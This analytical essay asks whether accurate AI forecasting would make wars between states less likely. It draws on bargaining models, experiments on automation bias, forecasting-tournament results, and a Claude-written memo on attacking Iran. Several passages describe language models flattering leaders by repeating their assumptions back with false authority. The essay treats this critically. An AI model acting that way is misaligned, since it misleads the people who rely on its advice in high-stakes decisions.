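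Suppose that A wrongly expects its later chance of winning to be 0.5. It then thinks it can insist on at least 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 in later years. If B concedes this year's prize, peace looks worth at least 240 to A, more than the 230 it expects from war, so A does not attack. An accurate forecast of the balance of power would therefore cause the war. The mistake might only postpone the fighting, since A would demand too much next year if it still believed the wrong figure. If it learned the truth by then, it would have no better option than to settle.

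Fearon points out that the declining state in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

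Territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of its main reasons was that it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Better analysis might have shown the Finns how likely this was, but it could not have made any promise from Stalin reliable.

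Predicting a war accurately also doesn't produce a deal that would prevent it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, describes how American officials published intelligence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The warnings were right, and publishing them helped build a strong coalition against Russia, but Russia still invaded. Accurate warnings were not enough to prevent the war, though this doesn't prove that a commitment problem caused it.

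Part of this argument has a good answer, because better information can remove one cause of preventive war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make, rather than economic growth. If its rivals could see such an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would last. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to make it secretly, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

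A declining state might also benefit from knowing what a rising state wants. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, presents a model in which a declining state is unsure whether its interests conflict with the rising state's. Limited containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. An AI assessment of the rising state's long-term goals could therefore prevent a war by showing that the goals are compatible. If it correctly showed that they are incompatible, it would give the declining state a reason to attack that it previously lacked.

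### Leaders who gain from a war their country loses by

The games above assume that a state and its leader have the same interests. Fearon makes this assumption deliberately, but in a footnote he calls leaders' private gains "very important empirically".

In the original example, the prize is worth 100, A wins with probability 0.6, and B will let A take up to 70. A's leader might bear none of the costs of war and gain the equivalent of another 25 from victory, perhaps through popularity or a more secure hold on office. War would then be worth 0.6 × 125 = 75 to the leader, which is more than B will concede, even though it is worth only 50 to the country. An accurate forecast would not change the leader's decision, because the leader isn't mistaken about anything.

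An accurate forecast would help if the leader were too optimistic. If A's true chance of winning were 0.3, war would be worth 0.3 × 125 = 37.5 to the leader, and B would let A take up to 40, so a leader who believed the forecast would settle. Accuracy can therefore still prevent some of these wars if the private gain depends on winning. A leader who expects to benefit from the fighting itself, for example because it silences opponents at home, has less reason to care about the odds.

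Another possible safeguard is to show the forecast to ministers, legislators or the public, who suffer more from the war than the leader does and might refuse to support it. But the leader may control who sees the forecast, and may put pressure on the people who produce it. *A Spy in the Fold* uses a 1967 dispute over the size of enemy forces in Vietnam as a case study of what happens when intelligence is subverted.

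Involving more people does not reliably make a government more cautious either. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an experiment in which groups of different sizes played crisis games under different voting rules. Their behaviour broadly fitted a theory of group choice in which voting can produce more or less bluffing, depending on the stakes, and did not match the standard prediction for fully rational players. This is also a reason to be careful with the numbers from games that treat each state as a single decision-maker.

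### Monitoring and shared models

Even if forecasts cannot make promises binding, AI might help by monitoring whether states keep them. How much this would help depends on why the promise is hard to believe. Suppose B's growing strength in the preventive-war example comes from a weapons programme, and B agrees to stop it. If AI could reliably verify from satellite images and trade records that B had stopped, A's chance of winning would stay at 0.6. War next year would then be worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to A, and B could keep the peace by conceding 60 or more of this year's prize.

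If B's strength came from a growing economy, there would be no programme to stop. A would see B's later demands without any monitoring but would be too weak to resist them. Monitoring is therefore most useful against secret cheating on an agreement that limits military power. It has to detect a violation while the other side can still respond, and without many false alarms, since a false alarm could trigger a preventive attack. B must also let the monitors see enough to reassure A without showing A where to strike.

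The other proposal is for both sides to consult the same model. This could help with a cause of war that Fearon suspects may matter more than secret information about military strength. Analysts in two countries may have the same facts and still disagree about who would win, because war is too complicated to predict. Fearon notes that if leaders reasoned as the standard theory assumes, a rival's refusal to back down would sometimes make them less confident of victory, but he knew of no clear case in any crisis. A model that both sides trusted could give them a common estimate based on public facts, which might bring two overconfident governments' expectations closer together.

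A shared model could not use secret facts unless the two governments supplied them, and each would have a reason to leave out its weaknesses or exaggerate its resolve. Fearon's result about free announcements applies to what they enter into a model as much as to what they tell each other. A neutral third party could keep the inputs secret, but that would not make the governments report them honestly. Fey cites earlier work with Ramsay showing that private information can make some risk of war unavoidable. Each government would also probably run its own model in private, with its own secrets included, and trust that one when the two disagreed. Even with a shared forecast of B's rise, A would have the same reason to attack.

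Automation can make a commitment more believable by taking a decision away from people. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which British members of parliament and the general public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, if they came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. The scenario was hypothetical, and the commitment was to carry out a threat, which could help an aggressor keep what it had taken. An AI decision-support system has no comparable effect, because it leaves leaders free to change their minds.

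## The view that AI advice distorts judgement even when it is accurate

In the games so far, leaders correctly combine a tool's result with their existing beliefs and choose the demand with the best average payoff. Some critics doubt that anyone in a crisis behaves like this. They argue that advice also changes how leaders picture the rival, what they notice and how hard they look for mistakes, and that some of this would happen even if the advice were accurate.

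Johnson, whose article on nuclear crises describes and rejects the hopeful view, makes this argument in the most detail. He starts with two activities that planners have usually kept separate. Forecasting uses data to estimate how likely an event is, while foresight imagines what could happen, without giving odds, to make people less surprised if it does. Generative AI can do both at once by producing a vivid story about the future with a percentage attached, and a busy reader may mistake the story for a prediction. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could make a crisis more dangerous.

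### Unlikely disasters that come to seem normal

Analysts risk their reputations when they predict catastrophes, because such predictions usually turn out to be wrong. Johnson cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who thought that analysts' reluctance to make bold assertions helped explain why the United States failed to anticipate Pearl Harbor. That risk doesn't constrain software, which can generate any number of catastrophic scenarios. Johnson fears that if a model often simulates a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners will get used to the idea, write it into their plans and eventually expect it.

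Even an accurate model could distort a leader's judgement. Suppose a model correctly puts the chance of a nuclear response at 2 per cent, and an analyst simulates the crisis 500 times. About ten runs end in nuclear use. A briefer would most want to show those runs, and a leader who has watched them may remember them better than the 2 per cent estimate.

Governments do need to prepare for unlikely disasters, and Johnson accepts that this is the purpose of foresight. But in a real crisis, a leader may act as if a 2 per cent chance were a 20 per cent chance.

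### Ambiguous acts with a confident label

Troop movements, alerts and exercises can usually mean several things. Johnson worries that software will reduce them to a single finding, such as "hostile intent, high confidence", and that officials who favour another reading will look indecisive. His example is Iran's retaliation against a US base in Qatar in 2025. Iran designed the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised it as a sign of restraint. Johnson thinks an AI system might have classified it simply as aggression, but he reports no test of this.

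Much of this worry is about the first condition, that models are accurate, because a model that misreads the rival's intentions is wrong about what the decision depends on. The rest is about presentation. A model may correctly put the chance of hostile intent at 70 per cent, but a leader who sees only the word "hostile" doesn't learn that there is a 30 per cent chance the rival's intent is not hostile.

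The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, which nearly led to a confrontation in 2026, shows how fast a confident finding can spread. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how it circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and caused immediate alarm, because it placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake about the cargo to an analyst. The story relies on four anonymous sources. Because the report was false, the case is better evidence for the dangers of inaccurate AI than for Johnson's argument.

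### Precautions that make the forecast come true

Johnson also worries that each side's system will treat the other side's precautions as evidence of an attack. His example is a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be making a show of force, but the admiral raises the alert level and disperses aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. China's system then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent.

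Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of language models, partly to examine how the models represent nuclear crises. He notes that critics have found such scenarios too deterministic and too likely to escalate. The story illustrates his idea well but is not evidence that real officials would behave this way.

The idea itself holds up, and it shows a weakness in the usual way of measuring accuracy. Suppose B attacks with probability 10 per cent if A stays calm and 40 per cent if A raises its alert level, because the alert frightens B. A raises its alert level whenever a forecast puts the risk above 25 per cent. A model that forecasts 40 per cent will be right because A reacts, and one that forecasts 10 per cent will be right because A stays calm. Over many such crises both models would be perfectly calibrated, but A would suffer four times as many attacks using the model that forecasts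 40 per cent.

Checking past forecasts against events would not reveal the problem. Government A would need a separate forecast for each of its choices: 10 per cent if it stays calm and 40 per cent if it does not. A trusted human adviser could start the same loop with a single alarming number, but software could make it faster, especially if both governments use it.

### Accurate figures and poor judgement

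Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher, see the main weakness in the person who receives the advice. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human failings. One of these is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a leader can know that a million people would die and still respond to the figure as a statistic.

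Evidence for this view comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could instead support a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end the war sooner with no further American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. Support was 31.6 per cent for the smaller strike and only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, for the larger one.

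Participants later saw the two nuclear strikes side by side, one killing 100,000 people and the other 2 million. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison made the difference between the death tolls matter much more. But support for using a nuclear weapon in either strike rose to 40 per cent, and most of those people chose the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin think 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million.

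The participants had explicit casualty estimates, so false information cannot explain the results. When software lists military options, an extreme option could likewise make the next most extreme one more attractive, even if every estimate is right. But the side-by-side comparison also removed most of the support for the worst option, so a well-designed list might restrain a leader.

The experiment supports the claim that accurate figures do not guarantee sound judgement, but its participants were members of the public, not leaders, and none of them used AI. Slovic and Lin also claim that AI will make judgement worse by delivering warnings and images faster than people can absorb them, which is plausible but supported only by argument.

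Numbing lowers the leader's perceived cost of war. In the earlier game, where B is tough 70 per cent of the time and A has an 80 per cent accurate tool, A gambles on the larger demand after a "soft" result only if war would cost it less than about 38. If war would really cost A 50 but its leader feels this as 20, the leader gambles, and the risk of war rises from zero to 14 per cent. The leader underestimates how bad a war would be, despite having an accurate tool and knowing its exact error rate.

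### Advice that seems human

Erskine and Miller expect language models to worsen people's existing tendency to defer to computers, because the models appear to deliberate, exercise judgement and reflect on their own answers. A president who believes that a recommendation came from careful ethical reasoning may be more willing to follow it and may feel less responsible for the consequences.

They also argue that language models never seek the truth and only predict which symbol is likely to come next, so that they "always make things up" and are sometimes right. This is a poor guide to how far a leader should trust a model, because its record on a given kind of question shows how often it is right, however it produces its answers. Their point about perception doesn't depend on this argument, since fluent prose can lead people to trust a model more than its record supports, even when that record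 is good.

Governments have tried to reassure the public by promising to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024. Erskine and Miller think this promise could lose much of its meaning, because a leader might still give the order but do little more than endorse an output that nobody in the room can check.

In a large government, different AI systems may give conflicting advice. The 18 US intelligence agencies often cooperate badly, and Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to build different systems. In a crisis, a president could then receive several conflicting assessments or a single compromise between them. The compromise may be worse, because it can hide disagreement that the president should know about. If three systems put the chance that a rival will back down at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, a leader who sees only the average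 of 50 cannot tell that they disagree.

Rivals might also find a government's behaviour harder to interpret. Erskine and Miller note that states judge each other on the assumption that decisions are made by people who feel fear and are capable of restraint. If leaders routinely accept a machine's recommendations, that assumption becomes less reliable, and signals that depend on it may fail.

Advice can also mislead leaders by agreeing with them. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may give leaders "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Johnson makes a similar point about language models' tendency to flatter their users.

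The tough-or-soft game shows how this could matter. A thinks B is tough with probability 0.4, so its best guess is that B is soft. A tool that repeats this guess will be right 60 per cent of the time but add no information. If A's leader mistakes the tool for an independent source that is 80 per cent accurate, hearing "soft" lowers the leader's probability that B is tough from 40 to 14 per cent. If a real source with 80 per cent accuracy then reports that B is tough, the probability only returns to 40 per cent, and A still makes the larger demand. Without the tool, the same report would have raised the probability from 40 to 73 per cent and led A to ask for less. The tool cancels out the good intelligence, and the risk of war is 40 per cent instead of 8.

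### Why a better tool may get less scrutiny

Accuracy and understanding may work against each other, because people learn to trust a tool by watching it succeed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article about medical AI, describes automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine's work. They are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Officials in the second week of a crisis could easily be working under these conditions. A system that is usually right may also give a wrong answer in an unfamiliar case, with as much confidence as before.

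Dratsch and colleagues tested something close to this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment described in a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

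This experiment is strong evidence that specialists will often follow a machine's incorrect suggestions, but weaker evidence that the machine's reliability was the cause. All the readers began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much those contributed. The tool was also wrong in 30 per cent of later cases, which is not especially reliable.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions they could always decline to answer. When AI advice was available, almost nobody declined. Participants were correct about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove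 it.

The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence about how an accurate tool would affect judgement. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is more worrying for crisis bargaining, because a leader who admits not knowing a rival's resolve has a reason to wait or ask for less.

A more accurate tool can still be worth having even if people check it less. Suppose a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and A's analysts catch half of its mistakes, so the leader receives a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases. If a new version is right 90 per cent of the time but the analysts stop checking, the leader still receives a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases. At 95 per cent accuracy, that figure would fall to 5 per cent even with no checking. Whether a more accurate tool helps therefore depends on how quickly scrutiny declines as accuracy improves,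 which has to be measured.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that participants made far fewer mistakes when software correctly flagged a prescribing error, but they missed errors when it gave no alert, and some acted on alerts that were wrong. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not increase over-reliance, which is some reason to doubt that the pressure of a crisis must make it worse. However, doctors can check a prescription against a reference book, while leaders have no equivalent source for checking an estimate of a rival's resolve.

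### What too much trust does to the risk of war

The tough-or-soft game can show when trusting a tool too much matters. A calibrated leader gives the tool's result the weight it deserves, while an obedient leader treats it as certain. The obedient leader demands 65 whenever the tool gives "tough" and 90 whenever it gives "soft".

Suppose first that B is tough 70 per cent of the time and the tool is only 55 per cent accurate. The tool is worth acting on only above about 58 per cent accuracy, so the calibrated leader ignores it, demands 65 and avoids war. The obedient leader demands 90 whenever the tool classifies B as soft. Because the tool misclassifies a tough B as soft 45 per cent of the time, the risk of war is 0.7 × 0.45, or 31.5 per cent.

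By contrast, obeying the tool makes war less likely in the earlier case, where the tool is 65 per cent accurate and B is tough 40 per cent of the time. The calibrated leader ignores the tool and demands 90 every time, running a 40 per cent risk of war, while a leader who obeys it runs a 14 per cent risk.

| How often B is tough | Tool's accuracy | Risk of war, calibrated leader | Risk of war, obedient leader |
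|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 0% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 70% | 80% | 14% | 14% |
| 40% | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Misunderstanding a tool can therefore cause wars by leading a cautious government to gamble, or prevent them by making a reckless government hesitate. In both cases, A's average result is slightly worse under the obedient leader, by 0.6 in the first and about 1.4 in the second. These losses are small enough that a government might never learn from experience that it was trusting the tool too much.

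The last two rows are a problem for the critics. When the tool is 80 per cent accurate, both leaders do exactly what it recommends, so too much trust does no harm. Too much trust becomes dangerous again if the tool's accuracy varies. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time in routine disputes, which make up most of its record, but only 55 per cent of the time in grave crises. A leader who relies on that record and assumes the tool is 80 per cent accurate in a grave crisis will behave like the obedient leader in the first row.

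### How supporters can reply

Human advisers have many of the same faults, as Johnson's own examples show. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts knew that playing down Saddam Hussein's weapons would anger their superiors. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's deferential intelligence service underestimated Ukrainian resistance. Software that flatters a president should be compared with a staff that may do the same. Machines could still be worse in one respect. Johnson points out that several AI systems may agree because their builders made them in similar ways, and a leader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

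Designers could also require a system to offer rival interpretations, such as the best case that a troop movement is defensive, before it estimates hostile intent. Johnson accepts that generative AI can challenge assumptions in this way, but he worries that it may also overload leaders and make them too cautious. In a Taiwan war game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson thinks such delays would probably raise tensions because commanders need to act quickly. That may be true when missiles are in the air, but in a dispute that lasts for weeks, a leader who pauses to question a recommendation is doing what the second condition requires.

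According to Erskine and Miller's summary of Vold's contribution to the same collection, Vold thinks decision support could improve strategic reasoning by helping commanders picture a situation, narrow down the possible courses of action and compensate for fatigue and emotion. Slovic and Lin's experiment suggests that narrowing the options needs care, because which options remain can change the decision.

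Another reply, from AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is that self-confident leaders will not defer to software on a decision about nuclear war. The article sees greater danger in arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This may be true of many leaders, but a leader who ignores unwelcome advice does not benefit from its accuracy, and may still welcome a tool that supports their view, which is the case Yarhi-Milo fears.

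Johnson describes the effects as "not deterministic". He allows that AI systems could support restraint under the right institutional and design conditions, and he recommends changes to training and procedure. His claim needs evidence that leaders with accurate AI advice do worse than leaders without it, but his article contains no experiment showing this.

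## How accurately models can predict what rival states will do

The arguments so far concern what accurate advice would do. Most of the evidence on whether current models are accurate enough to provide it comes from contests in which people and machines forecast the same real events.

### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus is a website that scores people and AI systems on the probabilities they give to future events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents already held five of the top ten places in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He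 now works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the models are close to competing with them.

Metaculus also runs a more rigorous comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best automated forecasting programs, which it calls bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

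On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 57 per cent and the humans 70, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.57/0.7), or about −20. At a score of −0.26, the two forecasts are almost identical.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but an average over many questions can still hide them. Suppose the humans give a war a 10 per cent chance and the bots give it 2 per cent. If the war breaks out, the bots lose 161 points on that question. The two teams shared 99 questions in spring 2026, so the mistake would lower the bots' average by only 1.6 points, and slightly better forecasts of elections and company results could make up for it. Two teams with equal average scores over a whole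 tournament might still differ greatly in how well they predict wars.

Individual systems also vary widely in accuracy. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that pooled every available system would lose most of the recent gains in accuracy.

### Results on war and diplomacy

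These scores cover all topics together. Metaculus lists geopolitics and nuclear risks among the 17 topics in its spring tournament, but it breaks down the results by question format. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones, and led by 3.5 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If the differences are real, the bots do worse on the formats most relevant to crisis bargaining, because a question about what a rival will do usually has a few distinct answers.

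Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This suits the questions Metaculus describes as typical, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In a crisis, the same instruction would make a bot lean towards predicting peace, which is usually right but doesn't help a leader spot the crises that lead to war.

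Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. Some of the questions draw on a database of political violence, but the comparison pools these with questions about share prices, economic statistics and other subjects.

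Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the people who made them worked largely alone. It also says few of the questions resemble the unfamiliar geopolitical problems its clients bring. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is ageing and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

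Good Judgment also suspects that some models copy market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had demonstrably beaten the prices they were given. A government trying to predict how a rival would answer a secret offer has no market price to consult.

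In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to predict whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level during a given month. A simple statistical formula that used recent figures on violence, without identifying the country, beat both models. In the four countries with the most media coverage per violent event, GPT-4o never predicted a rise, though five occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. The formula predicted all five but also gave 17 false alarms.

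Both models date from 2024, and Nemkova gave them only the country's name and the dates, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that now lead the tournaments. But GPT-4o did even worse overall when Nemkova added recent counts of violent events, so extra data does not always help a model. A government should ask whether any system it plans to buy can beat a simple formula.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The researchers chose 11 moments from the start of the war, gave the models news published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals. On the eve of the attack, the news described both a huge American military build-up and progress at talks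 in Geneva. All the models described a serious risk of war, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to the talks and interpreted the build-up mainly as leverage, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the build-up had become hard to reverse. From the same news, the models reached different conclusions about whether a government was bluffing, which is the judgement a bargainer most needs. However, one war is a small sample, and the 42 answers are not independent of one another.

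### What a rival would do if

Forecasting tournaments mostly use questions about what will happen, but a leader in a crisis needs conditional predictions, about what a rival will do if the leader takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody has shown this for conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected a new benchmark to give a clearer answer within months.

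Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because governments choose their demands based partly on what they expect rivals to accept. In the earlier game with an 80 per cent accurate tool, A demanded 90 only after the tool gave a "soft" result. B accepted in 48 of those 56 crises, or 86 per cent. A new model trained on this record without the tool's results would predict that 86 per cent of rivals accept a demand for 90. But if A made that demand of every rival, only 60 per cent would accept. The model's estimate would be accurate for the crises in which A demanded 90 but too high for rivals in general.

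Forecasters can reduce this error by accounting for what led governments to make their demands. Alexander notes that AI can work through far more combinations of circumstances than people can. But the most important circumstance may be a secret intelligence assessment, which will not be in the data. To measure how well models handle causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Researchers cannot replay a real crisis, and models that predict moves in a game well may not predict what governments will do.

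Alexander also says that top forecasters' skill has not carried over to AI progress, which they have repeatedly underestimated. He cites their summer 2026 forecast, which gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Forecasting methods that have worked well may fail when the future does not resemble the past.

### Predicting missiles and predicting people

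CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data. Software can calculate where a missile in flight will land, but whether a rival fires one depends on a decision its leaders may not have made yet. Much of what a government wants to know depends on both physical limits and human decisions. For example, fuel, transport and repair times limit how soon an army could attack, so a model might predict the earliest possible date fairly well but be unable to predict whether leaders will order the attack.

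A rival's strength is hard to turn into predictions, even though it seems to be the more physical half of the problem. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the standard measure of relative military power was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes would end. This measure, the capability ratio, compares countries' military, industrial and population resources. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did about ten times better.

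This result is encouraging for AI because the data contained useful information that the old measure did not capture. However, ten times a very small improvement may still be modest. The new measure also predicts how a dispute will end, not how much one side would concede to avoid a war.

Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an Economist article on AI forecasters, centers on whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can cross. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's theory implies such a limit for war. If state A knows that state B is strong, A demands less, so B's known strength does not cause a war. The same is true of anything else A knows. War comes from what A does not know, so nothing A can see distinguishes the crises that will end in war from similar ones that will end in a deal.

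Gartzke compares a government to an archer who adjusts for everything that regularly affects the arrow, so any remaining misses have causes peculiar to each shot. He expected researchers to become good at predicting crises but hardly better than chance at predicting which of them would become wars.

Gartzke's original example seemed to show that war would follow half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected this. In the example, the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost A 20. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*, and only B knows it. A's best demand is 40 + *C*/2, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/*C*. If *C* is 50, A demands 65 and the risk of war is 30 per cent. A model that forecast 30 per cent in every such crisis would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help A tell which rivals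 would fight.

The limit applies to information that A already has and uses well. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to both sides' private information might be able to predict wars, and an AI system that analyzes intercepted messages could have some of that information. A model could also find patterns in public data that A's analysts had missed. Gartzke also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average, but if leaders are regularly too optimistic, a model could correct them without secret information. The hopeful view is right only if at least one of these three conditions holds.

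Once A acts on better forecasts, the remaining wars will be those the forecasts missed. In the game with the 80 per cent accurate tool, all eight wars in 100 crises came after the tool classified a tough B as soft. Anyone who judged the tool only by those wars would conclude that it was always wrong, although it had prevented 32 others.

Commitment problems produce the opposite pattern, because they can cause wars that a model has correctly forecast. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare.

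### What a warning means when attacks are rare

A warning system can have an impressive record and still be wrong most of the times it gives a warning. Suppose that an attack follows in 2 per cent of crises, and that the system gives a warning before 90 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of the crises that stay peaceful. In 10,000 crises there are 200 attacks, and the system warns of 180 of them. It also gives 490 false alarms in the other 9,800 crises. After a warning, the chance of an attack is therefore

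180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 0.27.

A leader who knows that the system catches 90 per cent of attacks may take a warning to mean a 90 per cent chance of attack, which is more than three times the true figure. The system's overall accuracy of 95 per cent is also misleading, because a system that never gave a warning would classify 98 per cent of the crises correctly.

The system is still useful. A warning raises the estimated chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.2 per cent. A 27 per cent chance is high enough to justify contacting the rival government or looking for more evidence, but too low to be a good reason to strike first.

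What a system's warning means depends heavily on the base rate of war, and choosing that rate takes judgement. Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts* that the rate for all pairs of countries is almost useless, because most of them have nothing to fight about. He uses a research project that counts a dispute as a crisis only if leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. By that standard, 17 per cent of crises since 1945 became full-scale wars. A rate of 2 per cent would suit a broader category that included many milder confrontations.

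| Share of crises in which an attack follows | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 17% | 79% | 2.1% |

Escalation rates also vary within Rao's narrower category. Crises that began with violence escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war 61 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that began with a non-violent military move such as a mobilisation. Crises escalated this far 69 per cent of the time when leaders saw a threat to their state's existence and 37 per cent when they thought less was at stake. An analyst can usually learn from public information how a crisis began, but may still be trying to find out what the rival's leaders think is at stake.

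Deception would make the system even less reliable. If rivals learned to hide their preparations and the system caught only 50 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack after a warning would be 17 per cent. The chance of an attack without a warning would rise fivefold, to about 1 per cent. The leader would not know that the system had become less reliable until some attacks had come without warning.

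### Claude's memo on attacking Iran

The war with Iran also produced a test of AI as a presidential adviser. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the researcher Alex de Waal describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president. He asked it to cover the possible outcomes of joining Israel in attacking Iran, starting with the assassination of the Supreme Leader. He told it to use public material dated no later than 26 February 2026, two days before the attack, and it took about four minutes.

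The memo put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10–15 per cent, a prolonged regional war at 40–50 per cent, and a stalemate in which hardliners strengthened their hold at 35–45 per cent. It treated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, as a speculative fourth possibility. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, activate allied armed groups and strike American and Gulf facilities. It advised the president to weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

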